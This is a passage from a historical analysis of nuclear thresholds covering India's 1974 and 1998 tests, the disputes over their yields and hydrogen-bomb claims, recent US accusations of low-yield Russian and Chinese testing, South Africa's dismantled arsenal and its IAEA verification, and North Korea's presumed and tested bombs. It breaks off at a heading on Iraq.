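India exploded a nuclear device under the desert at Pokhran, in Rajasthan, on 18 May 1974, and announced five more tests there in May 1998. Its government acknowledged the explosions both times, so nobody had to work out who was responsible, unlike with the flash of 1979. American intelligence failed to predict the tests in either year. Scientists still disagree about how large some of the explosions were and whether one of them was a working hydrogen bomb.

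### The "peaceful" explosion of 1974

India called its first test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water, and India had promised both countries to use what they supplied only for peaceful purposes. In October 1970 the State Department had told India that nobody could distinguish a peaceful explosion from a weapons test. *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (Richelson, 2006), a collection of declassified documents, includes a 1965 estimate in which American analysts suggested that India might present an underground test as peaceful.

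The timing surprised American officials, although they had received good warnings. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) recounts that by early 1972 secret sources were reporting that India was about to test. That June a Japanese diplomat, Ryohei Murata, told them that India had decided to go ahead and that the site would be in the Thar Desert. He was right about the site and close to right about the decision, but American officials discounted his view because it was not his ministry's official one. In August the intelligence agencies put the chance that India had decided to test at "roughly even". Prime Minister Indira Gandhi apparently approved the final preparations the next month.

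Over the following 20 months the agencies wrote less about the subject. In January 1974 the American embassy in New Delhi judged an early test less likely than in previous years because the Indian economy was in trouble. A post-mortem that July blamed the failure to predict the test on the low priority that the Nixon administration had given to India. Analysts had asked for satellite photographs but never asked the photographic interpreters to study them. The post-mortem also argued that the estimate of August 1972 should have put the odds at 60–40 in favour of a decision to test, rather than 50–50. That would have been a better estimate, but the government had ignored the original one and probably would not have acted on slightly higher odds.

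Outsiders never agreed on the yield. India claimed 15 kilotons at the time, while Burr (2013) gives a range of 2 to 8 kilotons from seismic and other evidence. Milo Nordyke, a scientist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, first accepted a yield of 10 to 15 kilotons. He settled on 10 that October, after learning that the bomb had exploded in shale rather than hard rock. Two decades later, State Department analysts referred to the test in passing as a "near-failure".

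India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 but then went years without building bombs. That August, American agencies thought it would probably make a few in secret, though they weren't sure it had decided to. According to the National Security Archive, India made no basic decision to produce weapons until the 1980s. In July 1988 the CIA was still writing about "India's Potential to Build A Nuclear Weapon". Israel, by contrast, had built bombs without a known test.

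If the first test is the nuclear threshold, India became nuclear in 1974, more than five years before it decided to arm. But the gap also supports the argument that nuclear thresholds were clear in one respect, because India's test gave its rivals years of notice before India had an arsenal.

### How the United States missed the tests of 1998

India did not test again for 24 years, though it came close several times. In November 1995 American satellites photographed preparations at Pokhran, but one analyst called the evidence "clear as mud". The pictures showed trucks, people and cables that might run to a nuclear device, but the cables seemed to change shape from one day to the next.

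The State Department sent India a protest on 10 December. Ambassador Frank Wisner showed a satellite photograph to the prime minister's principal secretary and warned that a test would "backfire". President Clinton telephoned Prime Minister Narasimha Rao, who promised that India would act responsibly, and no test took place.

Historians disagree about whether the protest stopped the test. Richelson says India pulled back because of American pressure. Burr writes that Rao had authorised the preparations but was never going to go through with a test. State Department analysts similarly wrote in January 1996 that it would be "vintage Rao" to let his scientists prepare a test without permission to carry it out. If the analysts were right, the satellites had detected real preparations, but nobody had ordered a test.

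The protest also gave Indian officials a good idea of what American satellites could see, because the United States showed its photograph. When they prepared to test again, they concealed the work far better and told few people about the plan.

By then the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) had taken office, in March 1998, under Atal Bihari Vajpayee. Its manifesto had promised to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". Vajpayee had authorised test preparations during his brief first term in 1996. A few months after losing office, he had asked Wisner, "What if we start underground tests?", and the embassy concluded that he would favour a test.

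American officials nevertheless expected India to wait before testing. On 13 April 1998 the CIA judged that no change in India's nuclear policy was imminent. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best 1998) reports that Indian leaders told American officials that spring that they would do nothing hasty and were reviewing national security policy as a whole. Specialists at Livermore had a low opinion of Indian technology and thought India's scientists were wary of a test that might fail. India's announcement on 11 May that it had tested surprised the U.S. intelligence agencies.

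George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, said, "We did not get it right. Period." He gave a retired admiral, David Jeremiah, ten days to find out why. Jeremiah's report is still secret, but he described his findings at a press conference on 2 June. He said analysts had not believed that the BJP would keep its promise, and he recommended bringing in outside experts to argue for unpopular hypotheses. He also said the agencies collected far more satellite imagery than they could read, which left "an awful lot of stuff on the cutting room floor". According to Burr, some of that imagery could have given warning if anyone had analysed it in time.

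The 1974 post-mortem had contained much the same criticism. But better analysis of the pictures would have solved only part of the problem. In 1995 the analysts had studied the site closely and still could not tell whether India would test, because that depended on Rao's decision. Best adds that a warning in 1998 would not necessarily have let the United States stop the tests. Vajpayee was more eager to test than Rao had been, and his party had campaigned on it.

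### Claims and measurements

India announced three explosions on 11 May 1998: a 43-kiloton hydrogen bomb, a 12-kiloton fission bomb and a device of 0.2 kilotons. It announced two smaller ones on 13 May. Pakistan replied with tests on 28 and 30 May. Terry Wallace, a seismologist at the University of Arizona, carried out the first independent scientific study of both countries' claims. He concluded that both governments had exaggerated the power of their bombs by a factor of about four, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pakistan, India Nuclear Claims Called Inflated*.

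| Tests in 1998 | Official claim | Wallace's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| India, 11 May | Three devices, about 55 kilotons in total | 10 to 15 kilotons |
| India, 13 May | Two devices, about 0.8 kilotons in total | No explosion detected |
| Pakistan, 28 May | Five devices, 40 to 45 kilotons in total | 9 to 12 kilotons |
| Pakistan, 30 May | One device, 15 to 18 kilotons | 4 to 6 kilotons |

Early estimates of the yield of India's main explosion varied much more. The American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Devices Tested by India and Pakistan Perplex Scientists and Shake Prospects* (1998) lists an estimate of about 20 kilotons, which could be wrong by a factor of two, and another of 15 to 25 kilotons from the American weapons laboratories. Figures from the US Geological Survey suggested 30 to 60 kilotons, a range that would include the yield India claimed. David Albright, who ran a research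 institute on nuclear proliferation, called estimating yields from seismic data "an art, not an exact science".

### From ground shaking to kilotons

An underground explosion sends out body waves, which travel through the Earth's interior, and surface waves, which travel along the ground. Seismologists measure body waves on the mb magnitude scale and surface waves on the Ms scale. Both scales are logarithmic, so an increase of one unit means waves ten times as large.

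India's scientists defended their figures in Sikka, Roy and colleagues (1998), in *Update on the yield of May 11-13, 1998 Nuclear Detonations at Pokhran*. For surface waves they used a published formula, in which Y is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10:

Ms = 2.14 + 0.84 log Y

Solving for the yield gives

Y = 10^((Ms − 2.14)/0.84)

They averaged readings from several stations to get an Ms of 3.62. Subtracting 2.14 and dividing by 0.84 gives 1.762, which corresponds to a yield of 10^1.762, or about 58 kilotons. They called this a "perfect match" with their other evidence.

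The individual readings varied widely around the average. The Geological Survey's four readings ranged from 3.4 to 3.8, which the same formula converts to about 32 and 95 kilotons. One Indian station, at Bhopal, measured 3.9, which gives about 125 kilotons, more than twice what India claimed. An error of 0.1 in the magnitude changes the yield by roughly 30 per cent, so the close match at 58 is partly luck. Still, if the formula holds at Pokhran, even the lowest reading implies an explosion twice as large as Wallace's upper limit.

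The recording from Nilore in Pakistan gives serious reason to doubt that it holds. Walter, Rodgers and colleagues (2005), in *The May 18, 1998 Indian Nuclear Test Seismograms at station NIL* (the title misdates the test of 11 May), found that the surface waves there arrived upside down, as though the ground had collapsed inwards. Their preferred explanation is that the bomb released stress already stored in the rock, producing the equivalent of an earthquake of about magnitude 4.0, which swamped the explosion's own surface waves. They examined only one station, but if this happened on other paths too, Ms was partly measuring the released stress rather than the explosion.

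For body waves, scientists use an equation of the same form:

mb = C₁ + C₂ log Y

The constant C₁ depends on geology because some rock passes more of an explosion's energy into seismic waves. The same bomb can therefore produce different magnitudes at different sites. American seismologists learned this from Soviet tests under a treaty that limited explosions to 150 kilotons. Some used constants from the Nevada test site and estimated the Soviet yields at 300 to 500 kilotons, which would have been gross violations. Joint experiments by the two countries later supported yields near 150 kilotons.

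Wallace and a second group of Western scientists assumed that Pokhran resembled the Soviet site at Shagan River, where a bomb of a given size produces large waves. Sikka and colleagues objected that India lies on a different tectonic plate, and argued for a C₁ of about 4.05. They also thought the usual magnitude was too low, because the two large bombs were a kilometre apart on an east–west line and their waves partly cancelled in most directions other than north and south. Their correction raised mb from the Geological Survey's 5.2 to about 5.4.

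If C₂ in the equation is 0.77, which is within the range the Indian scientists gave, an mb of 5.4 corresponds to about 57 kilotons and an mb of 5.2 to about 31. The correction for cancelling waves therefore nearly doubles the estimated yield. The rest of the gap, between 31 kilotons and Wallace's 10 to 15, comes from the choice of constants for the rock.

India's scientists had chosen their value for C₁ to fit the 1974 test, which they now put at 12 to 13 kilotons, so it was not an independent measurement of the geology. They calculated that the 1998 explosions were 4.45 times as powerful, which gives 53 to 58 kilotons. The same ratio gives about 45 kilotons if the first bomb yielded 10, as Nordyke thought, and 9 to 36 if it yielded the 2 to 8 that Burr reports. Much of the argument about India's figure for 1998 is therefore about the 1974 yield it depends on, which outsiders had doubted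 for years.

Measurements taken close to the explosion or chemical analysis of the debris could establish the yield, but only India has this data, though its scientists published some close-in readings of ground motion that they said fitted 58 kilotons. The outside estimates have wider support, and the true yield was probably well below the official one. But the case against India's figure also depends on assumptions about rock that foreign scientists could not examine.

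### Was there a hydrogen bomb?

A hydrogen bomb has two stages. A fission explosion in the first ignites fusion fuel in the second, which can supply most of the yield. Rajagopala Chidambaram, the head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, said that India had tested a true two-stage weapon and kept the yield low to protect a village five kilometres away. He said India could have built a 200-kiloton weapon.

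Wallace thought that 10 to 15 kilotons was too small for a full test of a hydrogen bomb. But Ray Kidder, a former Livermore weapons designer, told the Los Angeles Times that a hydrogen bomb could have produced even a yield this low. Seismologists can determine the size and location of an explosion from its seismic waves, but they can't determine the bomb's design.

Later doubts came from people with better access. Arms Control Wonk's *India's H Bomb Revisited* (2009) cites a 1998 report that Livermore's intelligence analysts had concluded that the second stage failed to ignite. P. K. Iyengar, a former head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, calculated that perhaps less than 10 per cent of the fusion fuel had burned. In August 2009 K. Santhanam, who had directed the preparations at the test site, said the hydrogen bomb had yielded much less than India claimed.

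Santhanam's position makes his statement striking, but in public he relied on seismic measurements and foreign experts' opinions, which others already had. He and Iyengar also wanted India to test again, and a failed bomb was the best argument for doing so. India's weapons scientists had their own reputations to defend, and the official answer to such doubts was the one Sikka and colleagues had given in 1998. They said that outsiders had misjudged the rock and the layout of the shafts, and that the United States had itself tested thermonuclear devices with yields as low as 2.3 kilotons.

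By May 1998 nobody doubted that India could set off a nuclear explosion. But other governments could not tell from a declared test whether India could build a 200-kiloton weapon or only a 12-kiloton one, which would destroy a much smaller area.

### Tests that nobody detected

On 13 May the station at Nilore, 740 kilometres from Pokhran, recorded no signal at the time of India's two small tests. According to the Los Angeles Times, this meant that their combined yield was below 10 to 20 tonnes of TNT, whereas India had claimed 800 tonnes. The second Western group put the upper limit at 30 to 300 tonnes.

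Sikka and colleagues pointed out that this group had scaled its limit from the disputed yield of 11 May. If that explosion was about 60 kilotons, the limit rises to between 100 tonnes and one kiloton, and India's claim falls just within that range, near the top. The lack of a signal at Nilore is good evidence against the claim but does not disprove it. Governments usually worry that a state will hide a test, but India may have announced tests that never took place.

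Pakistan's claims were also in doubt. Its officials spoke at various times of up to seven devices, but Wallace found evidence of only two explosions. An American official told Congress that the number was "less than they said." Pakistan had made little effort to hide its preparations, and American intelligence expected the tests. The tests revealed less about Pakistan's weapons than they appeared to, because Pakistan had probably fielded some already.

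### Accusations against Russia and China

The limits of detection are again causing disputes between governments. In October 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' programmes. His energy secretary said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Schneider (2025) wants the United States to resume full testing and, in *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing*, quotes Senator Tom Cotton as saying the CIA had told him that both Russia and China had carried out supercritical tests. In such tests, a chain reaction sustains itself and grows, even if it releases very little energy.

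The United States holds that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids any such test, however small. Schneider thinks Russia counts an explosion as a test only if it yields at least a tonne. Earlier American findings were also more tentative than Cotton's. In 2020 the State Department said that Russian experiments had produced some nuclear yield, but that it did not know "how many, if any" of those in 2019 had been supercritical. The CIA has not published its evidence.

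American officials gave more detail about China. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an undersecretary of state, accused China of secretly testing a bomb at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020. On 17 February his colleague Christopher Yeaw said a station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from Lop Nur, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*, he said China had used decoupling, which means setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches the surrounding rock. The Chinese embassy called the charge "entirely unfounded" and an excuse for new American tests.

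The CTBTO, which runs the test-ban treaty's monitoring network, took neither side. In its first statement, on 6 February, its head, Robert Floyd, said the network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more and had detected all six North Korean tests (CTBTO, 2026). After Yeaw spoke, the CTBTO (2026) confirmed two very small events 12 seconds apart. Floyd said they were far below 500 tonnes and that nobody could confidently assess their cause from this data alone.

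Independent experts were also cautious. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that watches for nuclear tests, told NPR (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026) that the mix of waves was consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from a single station, so he could not rule out a natural cause.

Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform*, searched three days of recordings for faint signals resembling those of earlier events in the region. He found 30 possible events, 12 of them on 22 June, and most came during working hours, which suggests mining and other industry. He did not know the exact time of the alleged test. He judged that a cavity about 20 metres in radius could hide a one-kiloton explosion from seismic stations, but that gas leaking through cracks in hard rock might still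 reveal it.

By the Indian scientists' body-wave equation, a magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to an explosion of about 20 tonnes. If a cavity cut the waves to a tenth of their normal size, the magnitude would drop by one unit, so the same tremor could come from about 400 tonnes. Neither figure is an estimate for Lop Nur, because the equation was fitted to much larger explosions in different rock. But once analysts allow for this weakening of the waves, called decoupling, a tiny signal can fit an industrial blast, a small experiment or a militarily useful test.

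The test-ban treaty provides for on-site inspections that might settle such a dispute, but only once it enters into force, which still requires nine more ratifications. In *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*, an interview for the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Floyd told Chernenko that about 250 experts were rehearsing an inspection in Namibia in November 2026. The same month, Russia's envoy Mikhail Ulyanov urged nuclear states to keep strictly to their moratoria and promised a proportionate response if others tested. His remarks did not directly answer the American charge, as reported in *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global. Rusia amenință cu un răspuns proporțional* (Comănescu, 2026).

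On 30 September 2026, the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, describes the experiment as an imitation of the kind of test that China is accused of hiding.

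Russia and China have had nuclear weapons for decades, so none of this concerns a state crossing the nuclear threshold. A state testing its first bomb would probably want a larger explosion to show that it worked, and the network would probably detect it. But Hymans's view that no state could now test in secret looks too strong for explosions of a few hundred tonnes or less.

For India, the five questions have different answers in 1974 and 1998:

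| Question | India in 1974 | India in 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Was the advance foreseen? | The capability was, but not the date. In 1972 American agencies put the odds of a decision to test at about even. | The BJP had promised to induct nuclear weapons, but American analysts did not expect a test so soon. |
| Was the event detected? | Yes, and India announced it. | Yes on 11 May, as a single event. Nobody outside India detected the tests announced for 13 May. |
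| Was it attributed? | Yes. India claimed it. | Yes. India claimed all five tests. |
| Was the state's weapon status established? | No. India had a working device but did not decide to build weapons until the 1980s. | Largely. India could clearly make fission bombs, but the hydrogen bomb remains in doubt. |
| Did governments agree on it? | No. India called the explosion peaceful, while the United States saw no difference from a weapons test. | They agreed that India had tested nuclear devices, but not on how many or how powerful they were. |

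## South Africa's hidden bombs and North Korea's presumed ones

India tested a device years before it had an arsenal. South Africa finished six nuclear devices between 1979 and 1989, apparently without testing any of them, and disclosed them only after it had taken them apart. By contrast, American intelligence probably overestimated North Korea's arsenal. For nearly 13 years before the country's first test, it credited North Korea with one or two bombs, but the plutonium for them may never have existed.

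### A test site in the Kalahari

South Africa's programme began as research into nuclear explosives for mining. Its engineers chose the gun design and had a full-scale device ready by mid-1977, but the country's enrichment plant had not yet produced any highly enriched uranium for it. They had also dug two test shafts at Vastrap, in the Kalahari desert. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa’s Nuclear Weapons Program* describes their plan for a "cold" test that August, using depleted uranium, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. A true nuclear test was to follow in 1978.

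On 6 August 1977 a Soviet representative delivered a message from Leonid Brezhnev to President Carter. A Soviet satellite had spotted what looked like preparations for a nuclear test. Brezhnev wanted "energetic efforts" to stop South Africa from getting the bomb, according to the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa's Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023). The Americans apparently knew little about the site, and their draft reply asked Moscow for its coordinates, size and exact nature (Christopher, *Response to Soviet Message on South Africa*, 1977). An American satellite soon confirmed the find. U.S. officials could not tell whether a test was imminent, but they wanted to act at once in case delay made one more likely. Under heavy diplomatic pressure, South Africa abandoned the site that month.

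Both satellites had found a real test site. But the device intended for it contained no bomb fuel, so the planned test that alarmed two superpowers would not have caused a nuclear explosion. Eight months later, American analysts wrote in *South Africa's Nuclear Options and Decisionmaking Structures* that they were "still far from certain what the South Africans are up to".

The pressure stopped the test but not the programme. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb* (2006) includes an assessment from that August in which American agencies correctly predicted that outsiders could delay a South African bomb but probably not prevent it. By getting the site closed, the superpowers also lost their best chance of learning when South Africa succeeded. If they had left it alone, they might well have detected a nuclear explosion there within two or three years.

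### Six devices, five weapons

The plant had made enough highly enriched uranium for one device by the second half of 1979. South Africa completed that device in November, two months after the Vela flash. It was meant for a shaft in the Kalahari and could not be dropped from an aircraft.

Waldo Stumpf, who chaired the committee that later dismantled South Africa's bombs, explained their purpose in a conference talk (Stumpf 1995). In April 1978 the government approved a three-phase strategy. At first, it would neither confirm nor deny that it had a nuclear capability. If Soviet-backed forces threatened South African territory, it would consider privately telling the United States and perhaps other powers. If they still did not help, it would consider a public announcement or an underground test. South Africa never went beyond the first phase.

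Like the strategists of the 1960s, South Africa's leaders linked testing with deterrence, but they saved the test for an emergency. They mainly wanted to frighten Washington into helping, and they could do that later by testing a bomb they had already built.

South Africa's records are much better than Israel's, but when it became nuclear-armed is still debatable. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) gives December 1982 for the first deliverable prototype and August 1987 for the first production model to pass its engineering checks. It attributes the gap largely to rigorous safety work. Kelley, an American weapons engineer who examined the designs for the IAEA, is more critical in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2020). He found that a serious safety defect had left South Africa with no usable weapons from 1982 to 1988. Most of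 the usable ones date from 1988 and 1989. He counts only five as weapons, leaving out the 1979 device and a seventh that was never finished.

Stumpf, by contrast, remembered that devices followed "at an orderly pace". Kelley is more reliable here because he had no part in the programme to defend. On his account, South Africa had enough material for a bomb nine years before it had much that it could safely use, and it began dismantling the weapons soon after they were ready. The armed forces had never shown much interest, and their planners had not even specified a yield, though the designers expected 14 to 19 kilotons.

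### What outsiders knew

The United States did not know how far South Africa's nuclear weapons program had got in the 1980s. American analysts had taken years just to work out how the country enriched uranium. In November 1976 the CIA studied published photographs of the country's enrichment plant and concluded that it could make highly enriched uranium, but did not expect South Africa to need it.

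Dan Smith, who wrote the preface to Kelley's study, says that most analysts inside and outside government assumed in the 1980s that South Africa had a nuclear weapons programme. In September 1990 the Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa A-Arms Program Since ‘70s Told* (1990) reported on declassified documents in which the CIA dated the programme to at least the mid-1970s and said South Africa had "almost certainly" tested a bomb in 1979. The CIA was probably wrong about the test, though it was right about the programme. The US government had never said publicly that it thought South Africa could build a bomb.

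President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about the six devices on 24 March 1993. The Independent reported the speech as confirmation of "long-standing suspicions". Nobody could tell from these suspicions how many bombs there were, whether they worked or that South Africa had already destroyed them.

A strict count of nuclear tests would have missed South Africa. Hymans's asterisk for military-run programmes with enough fissile material would have applied to it in principle. But an analyst would have needed to know how much highly enriched uranium South Africa had, and its government kept that secret until 1991.

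### How the IAEA checked the story

De Klerk had ordered the dismantling in February 1990. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 as a state without nuclear weapons, and the last of the bomb uranium went back to the civilian nuclear agency eight weeks later. That October the government gave the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material. According to the Belfer Center, the inventory didn't mention a weapons programme. The treaty didn't require South Africa to disclose one, but Kelley (2023) recalls in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that the country had listed so much highly enriched uranium that foreign observers guessed where it came from.

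The inspectors needed to know whether South Africa had kept any back. They began with the enrichment plant. A plant of this kind sorts uranium-235 but does not create or destroy it, so the amount going in must equal the amount coming out:

F·x_F = P·x_P + W·x_W + L

F, P and W are the masses of uranium in the feed, the product and the waste. Each x is the share of uranium-235 in one of those streams, and L is the uranium-235 lost inside the plant. If South Africa had hidden some of its product, the left side would be larger than the right.

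A small error in measuring a plant's waste can make it look as if material for a bomb is missing. Suppose a plant has left 100 tonnes of waste (an invented figure). If the inspectors' estimate of its uranium-235 content is off by 0.01 percentage points, their accounts will be off by 10 kilograms of uranium-235, two-fifths of the amount the IAEA treats as significant.

In 1992 there was a discrepancy in the uranium balance for the pilot plant, which had made the uranium for the bombs. The inspectors went through many thousands of operating records with the South Africans and accounted for chemical losses specific to the plant. This reduced the discrepancy until they thought it "reasonable to conclude" that the balance was consistent. They also calculated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made, and the result matched South Africa's declaration.

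The weapons were harder to check because most no longer existed. South Africa had finished destroying its classified documents on 23 March 1993, the day before de Klerk's speech. The inspectors audited the transfers of bomb uranium to and from Armscor, the state arms company that made the weapons. They compared the surviving logbooks for each device with handwritten lists of dismantled parts, and checked the numbers on the parts that remained. In July they watched workers fill the Kalahari shafts with sand and concrete. But South Africa had kept no records of dismantling the 1979 device, or of the natural and depleted uranium that went into the programme.

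Inspectors could visit any site they asked for, but South Africa had ruled out questions about its foreign suppliers and about military delivery systems. Kelley thinks these limits were reasonable and did no harm. He was the only member of the team cleared to study weapon designs, and his part took about 30 working days.

American agencies were less easily satisfied. In the early 1990s the intelligence community's Nonproliferation Center and the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed over whether South Africa had declared all its nuclear material, and analysts wondered whether some had gone to another country. No evidence of deception has appeared since. The IAEA formally concluded only in 2010 that all of South Africa's nuclear material was accounted for and in peaceful use. By then it had lost most of its daily records of the 1993 visits. Some turned up in 2008, but a file clerk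 destroyed them.

South Africa helped inspectors at almost every step, but the inspectors still had to rely on records that its officials had chosen to keep. Inspectors in North Korea got far less help.

### From "better than even" to a flat assertion

In 1983 the CIA had "no basis for believing" that North Korea possessed the facilities or materials to develop and test nuclear weapons. According to Hymans, a National Intelligence Estimate in November 1993 put the chance that North Korea already had one or two bombs at "better than even", though the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented.

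The estimate rested on plutonium that analysts believed North Korea had secretly extracted from its reactor at Yongbyon before IAEA inspectors arrived in 1992. North Korea admitted to separating about 90 grams, far too little for a bomb, but the inspectors' samples suggested that it had reprocessed fuel more often than it said. In 1993 the IAEA used its power to demand a special inspection, which Kelley says it has almost never done, and North Korea refused.

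So there was good reason to be suspicious about North Korea's plutonium. But to have a bomb, North Korea would have had to extract enough of it and then build a weapon that worked. Clinton's officials tried, without much success, to remind people that the estimate only stated a probability.

By November 2002 the CIA no longer gave odds. It told Congress that "the North has one and possibly two weapons", and that this had been the American view for about a decade. It still attributed the weapons to plutonium produced before 1992, so it was repeating the old judgement in stronger words. It no longer mentioned the earlier dissent.

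Officials and commentators then treated the bombs as fact. Prominent liberal and neoconservative analysts agreed that North Korea's weapons helped explain why the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 and left North Korea alone. When Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, was asked in 2004 whether North Korea had turned its plutonium into weapons or only had the material, he answered, "What's the difference?" James Kelly, who had recently been the senior American diplomat for East Asia, said in 2005 that a test "would just tell us what we already know".

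In February 2005, according to Hamidi, North Korea's foreign minister declared that the country had become a nuclear state because it had "manufactured nukes for self-defense". The old argument about plutonium mattered less by then, because North Korea had expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002 and reprocessed about 8,000 spent fuel rods, which gave it enough plutonium for several bombs. The minister's claim could therefore have been true even if the CIA had been wrong about 1993.

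### The first test and what it proved

North Korea tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006. It had reportedly told China to expect a yield of about 4 kilotons, but Hymans puts the yield at 0.2 to 1 kiloton, the lowest of any country's first test. He concludes that North Korea "remained a non-nuclear weapon state in spite of itself", and that two American presidents had based their policy on a gross overestimate of its capability. Kelly had said that a test would teach him nothing, but the low yield was informative.

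Hymans's verdict is too strong. The device fell well short of its target, but it produced a nuclear explosion, and even half a kiloton would devastate the centre of a city. The target of only 4 kilotons also suggests that North Korea may have been attempting a compact device, which is difficult to build and was perhaps a step towards a missile warhead. Its failure would not show that the country was unable to build a heavier, simpler bomb. An American president could not have ordered an attack on the assumption that every North Korean bomb would fizzle.

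Hymans is not entirely consistent about this either. He concedes that even a small test puts a state "at least on the nuclear threshold", and his own list of ten states that have crossed the line includes North Korea. Jungmin Kang and Peter Hayes of the Nautilus Institute, whom he quotes in support, were more careful. They thought North Korea had a "peculiar and ambiguous status" because it had declared itself nuclear-armed and then shown that it did not yet have that capability.

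Hymans's case is stronger for the early 1990s. In May 2008 North Korea handed over some 18,000 pages of operating records as part of disarmament talks. Press reports said the records showed that it had taken no plutonium from the Yongbyon reactor before 1992. Hymans thinks so many documents would be very hard to fake, and regards the old estimate as wrong.

The records seriously weaken the estimate, but they came from the government under suspicion and are hard to reconcile with the inspectors' samples. As summarised in the press, they also don't match North Korea's earlier admission of 90 grams of plutonium. North Korea probably had no bomb in 1993, but nobody outside the country has proved this.

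In early 2010 Hymans also called the idea of a large North Korean uranium enrichment effort "quite suspect", partly because the evidence had relied on imports of aluminium tubes. That November North Korea showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall at Yongbyon that it said contained 2,000 working centrifuges. This shows that analysts could correct one overestimate and then underestimate, though it doesn't support the claim about the early 1990s.

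### Radioactive gas from three tests

Seismometers detected all six of North Korea's tests between 2006 and 2017. Analysts can usually tell an explosion from an earthquake by its seismic signal, but a large enough pile of conventional explosives would shake the ground in much the same way as a nuclear test. Radionuclides that escape can show that the explosion was nuclear. After an underground test, the one most likely to be detected is xenon, a gas that fission produces and that seeps through rock without reacting with it.

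| Test | Radionuclide evidence |
|---|---|
| October 2006 | American air samples taken two days later contained radioactive debris. A CTBTO station in northern Canada picked up xenon about two weeks after the test. |
| May 2009 | None that anyone could link to the test. |
| February 2013 | Nothing for 55 days, then xenon at a CTBTO station in Japan. |

The 2009 explosion left weaker proof that it was nuclear than the 2006 one did, although it was several times as powerful. The CTBTO had more xenon detectors by then, but they found nothing, probably because the rock had sealed the gas in. US intelligence could say only that North Korea had "probably" set off a nuclear explosion. Few experts thought it was a hoax, since North Korea would have needed to bury thousands of tonnes of conventional explosives without anybody noticing.

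In 2013 scientists could date the gas in much the same way as the Soviet debris of 1949. Xenon-133 has a half-life of about five days and xenon-131m one of about twelve, so the proportion of xenon-133 falls as the gas ages. After 55 days, less than a thousandth of the xenon-133 remains, compared with roughly a twenty-fifth of the xenon-131m. The ratio measured in Japan fitted the February test. But the gas was detected too late to show whether the bomb used plutonium or uranium. This mattered because a uranium bomb would have meant that North Korea had a second source of fuel, one much easier to hide than a reactor.

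### Claims of a hydrogen bomb

On 6 January 2016 North Korea announced that it had tested a hydrogen bomb. The White House said the same day that its initial analysis was not consistent with a successful hydrogen bomb test. The seismic signal was close to that of North Korea's 2013 test, and most outside estimates put the yield at around 10 kilotons or less. Some specialists suggested that the device was a boosted bomb, which uses a little fusion fuel to make the fission more efficient. The seismic data were not enough to resolve the question, as with India's disputed 1998 test.

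After its sixth test, on 3 September 2017, North Korea again claimed to have exploded a hydrogen bomb, and this time outsiders took the claim seriously because the explosion was far larger. Most estimates put it between 100 and 250 kilotons. That yield did not prove it was a hydrogen bomb, since the United States once got 500 kilotons from fission alone, though the distinction hardly matters for a city within range.

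Serious doubt about North Korea's arsenal ended in stages. The 2009 test removed some of the reasons for doubt, and the 2013 test removed most of the rest. After September 2017, it was no longer reasonable to doubt that North Korea had powerful working bombs. That was almost 11 years after its first test and nearly 24 years after American intelligence first thought it probably had a weapon.

An underground test doesn't show whether a warhead would survive a flight on a long-range missile, or how many warheads exist. SIPRI's 2025 yearbook estimated that North Korea had about 50, based largely on how much fissile material the country might have produced. The same kind of calculation had probably misled the CIA in 1993. Errors matter less now, because being wrong by ten warheads would no longer change whether North Korea counts as nuclear-armed.

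South Africa and North Korea present opposite problems for a government considering a preventive attack. South Africa could have built its whole arsenal while its enemies waited for a test. In the 1990s, North Korea's enemies might have attacked to destroy bombs that the country probably did not have, or held back for fear of them.

| Question | South Africa | North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Was the advance foreseen? | Yes. In 1977 American agencies expected that outsiders could delay a bomb but not prevent it. | Yes, but probably much too early. American agencies thought by 1993 that it was likely to have a bomb. |
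| Was the event detected? | Satellites found the test site in 1977. Nobody outside is known to have detected the completion of the bombs. | Yes. Seismometers picked up all six tests, though the 2009 test left no radionuclide evidence. |
| Was it attributed? | The test site was on South African soil, and there was no confirmed test to attribute. | Yes. North Korea announced its tests, which took place on its own territory. |
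| Was the state's weapon status established? | Only in 1993, after South Africa had dismantled the weapons. | Slowly. The 2006 test left it in doubt, and the 2017 test removed any serious doubt about working bombs. |
| Did governments agree on it? | No. Pretoria denied having a programme, and Washington did not publicly contradict it. | They came to agree that it had the bomb, but many governments still refuse to recognise it as a nuclear state. |

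## Iraq, underestimated in 1991 and overestimated in 2003

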